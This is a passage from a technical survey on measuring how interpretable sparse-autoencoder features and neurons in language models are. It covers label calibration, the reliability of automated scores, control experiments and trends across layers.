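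Labelling errors also shrink the differences between layers. With the same labeller, true rates of 80% and 70% become reported rates of 78% and 72%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 816 features per layer instead of 293. If the labeller's accuracy varies between layers, the reported rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose two layers both have a true rate of 70%, but the second contains more abstract features and the labeller's sensitivity there is 80% instead of 90%. The reported rates will be 72% and 65%. A study that compares layers should therefore measure Se and Sp separately for each layer, or at least for early and late layers.

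Features whose true label is known are hard to find. Artificial mixtures, such as Dreyer and colleagues' controls, are easier to label than real polysemantic features, so they probably overstate the labeller's accuracy. The alternative is to treat careful human labels as the standard.

### Using a few human labels to calibrate many automated ones

A language model can label a whole dictionary, but its labels may be biased. Careful human labels are better but scarce. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which is about choosing between service systems on the basis of written evidence, combines the two kinds of label in a way that also works for features. If F is the automated label (1 for monosemantic, 0 otherwise) and Y is the human one, then

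average of Y = average of F + average of (Y − F)

The researcher estimates the first average from all the automated labels, and the second from the features that also have a human label.

For example, a language model labels 10,000 random features from a large dictionary, 72% of them as monosemantic. A person then labels a random 300 of the same features, rejecting 36 that the model labeled monosemantic and accepting 12 that it did not. The average correction is (12 − 36) ÷ 300, or −8 points, which lowers the estimate to 64%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. Using only the 300 human labels would give a margin of 5.4 points.

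That is a modest gain for 10,000 automated labels, and its size depends on how often the two labellers agree. In the example they disagree on 16% of features. If they disagreed on only 6%, with 15 changes from yes to no and 3 from no to yes, the margin would be 2.9 points, about the same as with 1,000 human labels. Adding more automated labels hardly helps in either case, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction.

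*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* shows that a researcher can use the automated score and earlier results to choose which items a person checks, instead of choosing purely at random, as long as each item's chance of selection is known and above zero. The correction for each checked item is then (Y − F) divided by that chance. For example, a researcher could check every feature with a borderline explanation score and one in ten of the others, and give each feature checked from the second group ten times the weight. Very low chances of selection are risky because a single surprising label can then shift the whole estimate.

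This method makes the automated rate match what the human labellers would have reported for the whole set. If the labellers saw only top examples and missed the weaker meanings, the calibrated rate will have the same error.

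## Do the labels measure what they claim? Repeats, controls and shortcuts

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. A labeller that called every feature monosemantic would be reliable, but it couldn't distinguish features with one meaning from features with several. Several recent studies test the measures, either by repeating them with small changes or by applying them where a high score would be suspicious.

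### Scoring the same features again

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the automated pipeline at a time. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and made four kinds of change:

- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
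- **Draw.** The explainer received 10 passages drawn at random from the 100 that activate the feature most. The researchers repeated the draw five times.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash paraphrased each description three times.

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ²_between ÷ (σ²_between + σ²_within)

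Here σ_between is the spread of typical scores between features, and σ_within is the spread of one feature's scores across repeats. If σ_between is 0.1 and σ_within is 0.2, the ICC is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. An ICC of 1 means that repeats always agree, while 0 means that a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Estimates can be slightly negative. The researchers treat 0.75 or more as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

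| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores depend heavily on the test passages, but hardly on the description's wording or which model writes it. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.65 every time, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, so comparing descriptions can't replace repeating the scoring.

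The low ICC for detection is partly due to a coarse test. With 10 activating and 10 silent passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, and the features in a single Pythia draw had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. More test passages would help, and so would averaging over several draws. By the standard formula, the average of m draws has a reliability of

m × ICC ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

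To reach 0.75, a researcher would need about 14 draws per feature on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

### Steady averages, unsteady features

Across the five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. Errors on individual features largely cancel out in an average. With 239 features and a spread of 0.055, the standard error of the average would be about 0.004 even if every difference between features were due to chance. The average simulation score varied much more across the same draws, from −0.12 to 0.52.

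The ranking of features was much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from separate draws. For detection and simulation, the overlap was close to or below the 0.4 features that two random lists of 10 out of 239 share on average. But after rewording, about nine of the top ten detection features on Apertus stayed the same. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw may therefore be picking almost at random.

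Noise can also distort an interpretability rate without changing the average score. Suppose the true scores average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so 7% of features score at least 0.9. If repeated scores for the same feature also have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 14% of features will reach 0.9 in any one run, and many of those features will differ from run to run.

Score changes between corpora are harder to interpret because a feature can be specialised. A feature for program code may have a clear meaning on code but only a few stray firings on Wikipedia, so a difference between its two scores would be informative. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a less likely explanation because both are general text. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so some of the disagreement must be the same noise that comes from redrawing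 passages. To separate this noise from the effect of the corpus, a researcher can redraw passages within each corpus and check whether scores differ more between corpora than within them.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the choice between three SAE designs, which accounted for at most about 15%. This is a good reason not to compare scores from separate papers. It matters less when a study scores every SAE with the same pipeline, because much of the pipeline variance is noise in individual features, which averages out.

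They used a single judge throughout. Liu and colleagues tested a change of judge by having GPT-5.6 Sol rescore descriptions of 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for descriptions of a feature's effect on the output, and on 80.4% for explanations that connect the input to the output. These percentages are not corrected for chance. In *C²R*, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave scores that correlated at more than 0.81 with the originals for every SAE design tested. Changing the judge seems to matter less than redrawing the passages, though these studies used different scores and features.

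### Scores from models that have learned nothing

A simple test of validity is to apply a measure to a model with random weights. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights |
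|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Initial | The model's random weights before any training |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight table |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | As above, but with the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Control | The trained model, given a new random vector for every token, even when a word recurs |

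Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged descriptions of 100 features drawn at random from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

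The random models used as a control may score well because they still receive the same vector each time a word occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model fires on "papers", whether the word means academic papers or a driver's documents. A feature from a re-randomised model fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

Random layers can also preserve sparse structure already in their input. If the input is a sum of true features, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with a ReLU may also make their input sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

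The "papers" feature is still monosemantic by the definition used here, because it responds to one describable property. Its high score does not show that the model has learned a concept or uses it in a computation. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. But if a trained layer had an interpretability rate of 70% and a randomised copy had 65%, most of the 70% would not be evidence of what training achieved.

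To look for the missing difference, they propose measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is token v's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. The entropy H is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token and ln 8, or about 2.08, for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in randomised models it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

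Entropy is only a rough proxy for abstractness. A feature that fires on "trumpet" and "Monday" has higher entropy than one that fires on "Monday" alone, but it is no more abstract. The control model's features had consistently high entropy and poor explanation scores. High entropy together with a high explanation score is better evidence of abstractness, because it means that one description covers many different words. Heap and colleagues found such features in the trained model but not in the randomised ones.

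Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. On the trained model Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first fixed its dictionary directions at random values, the second fixed its encoder weights at random values, and the third kept each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, based on a single training run. They also scored close to ordinary SAEs on two tests of usefulness, with 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

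However, these SAEs are only partly random. When the dictionary is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, which affects the explanation score. A limit of 0.8 also lets the directions change considerably, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be new. The experiment therefore shows that a high score does not require well-learned dictionary directions, but not that an entirely random SAE would score 0.87.

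### Test data that gives away the answer

A judge could also score well because of how a researcher built the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. The main sample was 500 random features from an SAE on GPT-2 Small, with 1,001 stored runs. In a typical run, the judge saw 20 passages on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't, all with some tokens marked.

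The number of marks gave the answer away:

1. In activating passages, the program marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation, for an average of 1.9 marks.
2. For silent passages, it counted all the active tokens in the activating passages, including weak ones, and rounded the average up. Every silent passage in the run got that number of marks, 3.6 on average.
3. A rule can therefore answer "no" when a passage has exactly the number of marks used for silent passages, and "yes" otherwise.

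This rule ignores both the description and the text, but its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same runs. The rule had an advantage, because Chen supplied it with the number of marks used for silent passages. A second version without this information answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the run's maximum. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but its result on only 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B was inconclusive. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code.

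Other test sets have similar flaws. In Neuronpedia's 17-token passages for GPT-2, the strongest activation is on the middle token 91% of the time. Predicting activity only on that token in every passage gives a simulation score of 0.73. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. On 400 neurons, predicting constant activity throughout those five passages and none in the rest scores 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions, made without seeing the order, score 0.160.

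The judges may not have used these cues. To test this, Chen gave silent passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499, about chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. Removing the cues also barely changed the gap between two Gemma SAEs, at least with this judge. Paulo and colleagues' judge had a fuzzing score of 0.51 when given random descriptions, which also suggests that it gained little from such cues.

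Chen concludes only that the level of a score on this data is weak evidence that the description is good. The study does not show that published rankings are wrong. A direct test on 49 features did not show that the position cue changed their order, but the test was not very sensitive, since it also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted in half the features.

According to Chen, a score counts as evidence for a description only if the judge beats the best rule that ignores descriptions when given the real description, but not when descriptions are shuffled between features. On new passages cut at random positions, the commercial model Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Descriptions can therefore help a judge predict activations even without the position cue.

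Repeating a measurement would not have exposed these flaws. A cue present in every run raises every score without making the scores less consistent, so a high ICC does not rule out such a cue.

### When a shared word looks like two meanings

The errors so far make features look easier to interpret than they are, but ambiguous words can make them look harder. If a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about lenders and texts about rivers, a labeller may call it polysemantic and cite superposition, although the neuron may be responding to the word itself.

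Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters with 407 ambiguous words in nine models. They paired sentences in four ways, combining the same or a different word with the same or a different meaning, and compared the neurons' activations at that word. In every model, two meanings of one word produced more similar activations than two words with one meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare models and layers, they divide this difference by the full range:

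ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (both the same − both different)

A ratio above zero means that sharing a word adds more similarity than sharing a meaning. For LLaMA-2-70B it was 0.45.

In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features active on ambiguous words fired about equally for both meanings. A dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. Among neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. The test set consisted of ambiguous words, so this is not an estimate for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure, about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label (6.5% in layer 6). They call this a conservative lower bound.

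A feature that fires equally for both meanings of a word does not necessarily respond to the word itself. One example is an SAE feature that fires equally for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may be a dense feature whose function is unrelated to any of these words.

A feature that fires on every "bank" and nothing else is monosemantic by the definition used here, because "the word bank" describes all its firings. A program that clusters examples by topic would give it two meanings, so a study should state in advance whether a shared word counts as a single meaning.

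### Features that change with the training seed

A correctly labelled feature may still exist in only one SAE. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's dictionary directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own direction.

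The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time) and 10% were unstable (reappearing at most 5% of the time). The unstable share fell at first with training on more text, then levelled off at about 8%.

Stable features also got better detection scores, and the share with a perfect score was 4.5 times as high as among unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, although four times as many were removed to allow for their lower firing rate.

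Unstable features can still capture some real structure. As with dense features, SAEs with different seeds found nearly the same subspace but divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 true features shared a plane. SAEs found the plane, but the individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time. A label such as "words starting with Tro" may therefore describe how one SAE divides a subspace more than it describes a unit of the model.

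The unstable share also depends on the SAE design. It was 9.8% in the main design, which keeps the 64 largest activations, and 0.3% in one SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty. But the more stable SAE accounted for less of the variation in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

Comparing features across seeds can expose a problem that explanation scores alone would miss. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although detection scores could still be high. Stability is only a test of reliability, though, because an error that every training run makes would also look stable.

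### Controls and reporting

Each of these studies suggests a check that a labelling study could add:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score the same features on several draws of passages | Scores that change by chance |
| Run the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the model | High scores that require no learning |
| Freeze part of the SAE at random values | High scores that don't depend on what that part learned |
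| Shuffle the descriptions, and score simple rules that ignore them | Test data that gives away the answer |
| Compare two meanings of one word with two words for one meaning | Word forms mistaken for meanings |
| Train SAEs with several seeds | Features that depend on the random start |

Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions, keeping the marker that opens a text, and giving silent passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones. For simulation, Chen would separately report how well the judge ranks tokens within a passage, because otherwise a judge can get credit just for recognising which passages are active overall.

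Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum list of what to report:

- the corpus, with its size and type of text
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC

They suggest redrawing passages as the default check. This is practical for a small study, since the five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as chance. The second threshold is lenient. With 250 features, lists of ten would pass if pairs of them shared an average of 0.8 features, so a researcher who plans to study particular features should require far more overlap. Their recommendations also omit the judge, which they never varied in their experiments.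 Liu and colleagues found that two judges disagreed on 13% to 20% of pass decisions, so a study should also report the judge's name and version.

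## How labels and scores differ across layers

The best human data comparing layers come from Kissane and colleagues, who trained an SAE on the attention output of each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and rated 30 random live features per layer. On average, they judged 80% of the features interpretable, but the rate ranged from 97% in layer 0, the first layer, to 60% in layer 8.

### Twelve layers rated by hand

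An attention block has heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, and each head copies information from earlier tokens in its own way. The SAEs decomposed the combined output of a layer's heads. For each feature, the two raters saw its top 20 examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, the tokens it promotes, the earlier tokens that contributed most to its activation, and each head's share in the feature. They applied fairly strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. They left out features that did not fire on any of 100,000 inputs.

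The paper gives percentages, and each one matches only one possible count out of 30. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Layer | Interpretable, out of 30 | Rate | 95% interval | Features active per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 97% | 83% to 99.9% | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 26 | 87% | 69% to 96% | 20 | 78% |
| 2 | 29 | 97% | 83% to 99.9% | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 23 | 77% | 58% to 90% | 15 | 84% |
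| 4 | 29 | 97% | 83% to 99.9% | 15 | 88% |
| 5 | 24 | 80% | 61% to 92% | 20 | 85% |
| 6 | 23 | 77% | 58% to 90% | 19 | 82% |
| 7 | 21 | 70% | 51% to 85% | 19 | 83% |
| 8 | 18 | 60% | 41% to 77% | 20 | 76% |
| 9 | 23 | 77% | 58% to 90% | 21 | 83% |
| 10 | 24 | 80% | 61% to 92% | 16 | 85% |
| 11 | 19 | 63% | 44% to 80% | 8 | 89% |

Loss recovered measures how well the SAE's reconstruction can replace the layer's real output:

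loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 when zeros replace the attention output, and is 3.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. The SAE then recovers 80% of the loss increase caused by the zeros.

### Testing the decline

If every layer had the same true rate of 80%, one would expect about 24 interpretable features and 6 others in each sample. The chi-square test measures how far the counts depart from this:

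χ² = Σ (count − 24)² × (1/24 + 1/6) = 152 × 0.208 = 31.7

The test has 11 degrees of freedom because the total is fixed, so only 11 of the 12 layer counts are free to vary. If the rates were the same in every layer, a value this large would occur about once in 1,000 times, so the rates almost certainly differ.

In the first six layers, 160 of 180 features (89%) are interpretable, compared with 128 of 180 (71%) in the last six. The 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 26 points, but choosing this split after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence. Fitting a straight line to all 12 rates avoids that choice. The line falls by 2.6 points per layer, from 94% to 66%, and accounts for 17.6 of the chi-square statistic of 31.7 for differences between layers. The remaining 14.0 could easily be chance (p = 0.17). A single drop after layer 4, from 91% to 72%, fits about as well as a steady decline.

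These tests treat the choice of features as the only source of random variation. But each layer has only one SAE, and a second training run on the same layer might give a better or worse dictionary. An analysis that allows for this by treating each layer as a single data point still shows a decline, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.2 points per layer (p = 0.005).

The data don't support ranking individual layers. No two neighbouring layers differ at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The pairs closest to significance are layer 3 and each of its two neighbours, with 23 against 29 (p = 0.052). Even the largest gap in the table, 29 against 18, has a p-value of 0.001, which is slightly too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs.

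### What the features respond to at each depth

Three studies report findings at different depths. Elhage and colleagues explored neurons in their SoLU models, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, and Liu and colleagues compared SAE features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Depth | Neurons in SoLU models | Attention heads in GPT-2 Small | SAE features in Gemma 2 2B |
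|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Words made of several tokens; one word in one language, such as "die" in German | Layers 0–3: mostly single tokens and pairs of tokens | Layer 0: word pieces, capitals, punctuation. Layer 6: associations between words |
| Middle | Abstract ideas, such as numbers that count people | Layers 4–9: increasingly complex concepts, such as families of related verbs | Layer 12: a transition, with only indirect effects on the output |
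| Late | Turning words back into tokens, such as firing on "st" when "rag" comes next, as in "stragglers" | Less abstract again | Layer 18: complex meanings. Layer 24: closest to the output |

All three describe simple patterns in early layers and more abstract ones in later layers. None gives the share of features with a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues call their description very preliminary, and it is based on models designed to be readable. They had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models, despite significant effort.

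### Crowded early layers

Sparse probing helps explain why early neurons are so hard to read. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only k neurons, so with k = 1 it finds the neuron that best predicts the property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used this method on more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

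In early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either half in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly until the researchers tested them on a wider range of text, where they fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security", and each also fires on many other things. Those other things differ between the neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Word sequences are well suited to sharing neurons because only one sequence of a given length can end at any token, so two of them never occur together and interfere.

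The researchers compared whole layers using the neurons' weights. In their idealised model, a neuron that detects word sequences in superposition has large input weights and a large negative constant. Suppose "social" and "security" each add 10 to a neuron's total and the constant is −15. The two words together give an activation of 5, but either one alone gives a total of −5, so the neuron stays inactive. The constant also blocks small interfering signals. The researchers multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its constant, and the results for early layers differed sharply from those for later layers. They concluded that the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This conclusion depends on the idealised model, and the comparison does not measure how many early neurons are polysemantic.

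The clearest candidates for monosemantic neurons were mostly in the middle layers. These "context neurons" fire on a whole kind of text, such as French, US patents or Go code. One fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% but barely changed it on other text.

Even so, the researchers say that proving a context neuron has only one meaning is extremely difficult. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages. Another neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score. The researchers also expected to find context neurons and searched for them, so these examples don't show that most middle-layer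 neurons have a single meaning.

Top examples can make early layers seem to have many more features with a single meaning than they do. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on many unrelated word sequences, but 16 of its 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens of text were German words beginning with "Schönhe". That is 80%, the SoLU raters' threshold, so the neuron might well have passed their test.

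### Automated scores by layer

Explanation scores for neurons mostly get worse with depth. Atkinson and Feucht describe the GPT-2 XL scores as quite low and falling further in deeper layers. OpenAI says its method works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Atkinson and Feucht also describe a study of BERT in which scores fell in later layers. That study scored learned directions by how strongly they responded to newly written text matching their descriptions.

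This seems to contradict sparse probing results, which suggest that neurons in early layers are the most polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron can still score well if its description lists its meanings. A neuron that fires whenever a sentence describes music has one meaning, but it may score badly if the judge has to predict its activation on every token.

SAE features show a similar decline in one early study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of small Pythia models and scored 150 features per layer by simulation. They compared these with several other sets of directions, including random ones and those from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives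 in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the alternatives in the final layer.

Scores within a layer varied widely. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. If that spread is typical, an average over 150 features has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the study could compare averages but not individual features. Cunningham and colleagues suggest three reasons why the lead shrinks in later layers. SAEs may work less well there, later features may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, and many later features may be easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the explainer was not given. For example, one feature in layer 5 fires on tokens inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis.

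Larger SAE suites could show how scores differ across layers, but few have comparable published scores for each layer. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs for *Llama Scope*, covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o graded 128 features from each of layers 7, 15 and 23, for each of two SAE designs. With 256 features per layer, the study could have detected a drop from 90% to 80% interpretable. But the paper shows these scores only for layer 15. It also reports a manual check that found about 10% of features uninterpretable, but doesn't give separate figures for each layer.

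*CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on contrasting texts, compared layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the highest scores in layers 10 and 15. Its score for an SAE depends on the single feature with the most extreme response, and most features respond weakly. The peak in the middle layers therefore reflects the strongest single responses and may have little to do with the share of features that have a clear meaning.

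Liu and colleagues found that ratings rose in a late layer rather than declining. Their system revises each explanation over several rounds, using both the activating text and the feature's effect on the output. The final overall rating was 3.94 in layers 0 and 18 and 4.28 in layer 24. Layer 18 started at only 2.62 and improved more than any other layer. Since layers 0 and 18 ended with the same rating, layer 0 must have started higher, so using only the first explanations would have made layer 18 look harder to interpret than layer 0.

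Explanations of the output showed a different pattern. They initially scored 0.230 in layer 0 and 0.468 in layer 24, but after revision they scored 0.682 and 0.697. Much of the difference between layers therefore depended on how much the system had revised the explanations. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a tendency in how easily an explanation can be recovered.

The effect of model size can also be mistaken for an effect of depth, since larger models usually have more layers. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) measured how strongly neurons favour one property over others across the layers of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the larger models had lower scores. Comparing late layers of a large model with early layers of a small one would therefore mix the effects of size and depth.

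### Why neurons and SAE features can show opposite trends

Suppose an early layer has four neurons and represents six compound words, each by a different pair of neurons. Every neuron then fires on three unrelated words, so none of the neurons is monosemantic. An SAE with at least six features can give each word its own feature, and a rater will recognise all six at once. Now suppose a late layer has four neurons, each with its own abstract meaning, and the SAE finds the same four directions. If the rater recognises only three of the four meanings in the time available, the results are:

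| Unit | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0% | 75% |
| SAE features | 100% | 75% |

Across the same layers, the rate rises with depth for neurons and falls for SAE features. This could explain why sparse probing shows the most superposition in early layers, while Kissane and colleagues find the most interpretable SAE features there. The comparison is not direct, though, because their SAEs cover attention outputs and the probes cover MLP neurons.

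Trends across layers also depend on where the activations come from. An attention output or a set of MLP neurons belongs to one layer, but the residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so a late layer's stream can still contain what early layers added. An SAE trained there may learn simple token features alongside abstract ones. All else being equal, the trend across layers should be flatter for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP outputs.

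### Other explanations for a trend

Kissane and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for each layer, except for layers 5 and 7, where the dictionaries were twice as large. Raters found 75% of features interpretable in those two layers and 78% in layers 4, 6 and 8, so the larger dictionaries made no visible difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger dictionaries barely changed the average monosemanticity score in an image model, although they contained more high-scoring features.

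A dictionary size that is adequate for one layer may be too small for another. Kissane and colleagues point out that their SAE for a separate two-layer model had about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary had 50,000 tokens. True features missing from the dictionary may appear as mixtures of the features in it. If later layers represent more things, a dictionary of fixed size will leave out more of them.

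**Sparsity.** *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compared SAEs that keep 32 active features with SAEs that keep 128. In the two standard designs it tested, the SAEs that keep 128 tended to have lower detection scores. If the SAEs for later layers have more active features, detection scores could therefore decline across layers because of the difference in sparsity rather than the layers' contents.

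Differences in the number of active features probably don't explain the decline in the interpretability rate in GPT-2 Small. Across the 12 layers, the correlation between the two is only −0.28, and it is 0.07 without layer 0, which has just three active features per token. Layer 11 has the second-fewest active features but also the second-lowest interpretability rate.

A fixed sparsity penalty can also act differently on each layer because activations grow with depth, as in Bloom's SAEs for the same model. To avoid this, He and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard size before training and used the same number of active features in every layer.

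**Reconstruction quality.** An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly may have less interpretable features because it has failed to find the right directions. Layer 8 has both the lowest interpretability rate and the lowest loss recovered, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.58 across layers. But layer 1 has a rate of 87% with only 78% of the loss recovered, while layer 11 has a rate of 63% with 89% recovered. The correlation between depth and the interpretability rate is −0.75, or −0.72 after adjusting for loss recovered, though the adjustment is rough with only 12 layers. Loss recovered is also hard to compare between layers because it depends on how much the loss rises when each layer's activations are replaced with zeros.

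**Excluded features.** Kissane and colleagues' figures of 89% for the first six layers and 71% for the last six leave out dead features. In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, about 12% of features are dead in the first six layers and almost none in the last six. At those rates, the figures would become 78% and 71% of the whole dictionary, and most of the gap would disappear. This is only an illustration, because Bloom's SAEs cover the residual stream and Kissane and colleagues' do not. Counting dense features could instead widen the gap in a model like Gemma 2 2B, where they become more common in the last two layers and are often hard to label.

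If one MLP block creates a model's massive activations, SAEs before and after that block receive different inputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs that handle the direction of greatest variation separately, and measured how well a judge could use a feature's description to tell activating text from other text. For the 100 most important features in a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. When the two language models swapped the roles of explainer and judge, it rose from 0.669 to 0.743. The study tested only one layer per model, so it does not show a trend across layers, but an effect this large could produce a jump in scores between neighbouring layers.

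Ait Hou and Hwa found that the influence of a shared word, relative to a shared meaning, declines with depth, most steeply in BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA. A measure that counts each meaning of "bank" separately will therefore tend to overstate polysemanticity more in early layers. Correcting for this could shrink an apparent rise with depth in the share of features that have a single meaning, or make an apparent fall steeper.

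**Concepts that are hard to describe.** The whole decline could occur if the raters missed modestly more abstract features in later layers. Suppose 85% of features in both halves of the model have a single meaning, and the raters wrongly accept 30% of the rest. They would report the observed 89% in early layers and 71% in late ones if they recognised 99% of the single-meaning features in early layers and 78% in late ones. The interface displayed the heads of each feature's layer, so the raters may also have known the feature's depth, which could have affected their expectations.

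One feature in the two-layer model shows how a single meaning can look like several. It fires the second time a token appears, if "board" came right after it the first time. For example, after "blackboard", it fires the next time "black" appears. Almost any token can activate the feature, so a rater who looks only at the tokens it fires on would see a list of unrelated words.

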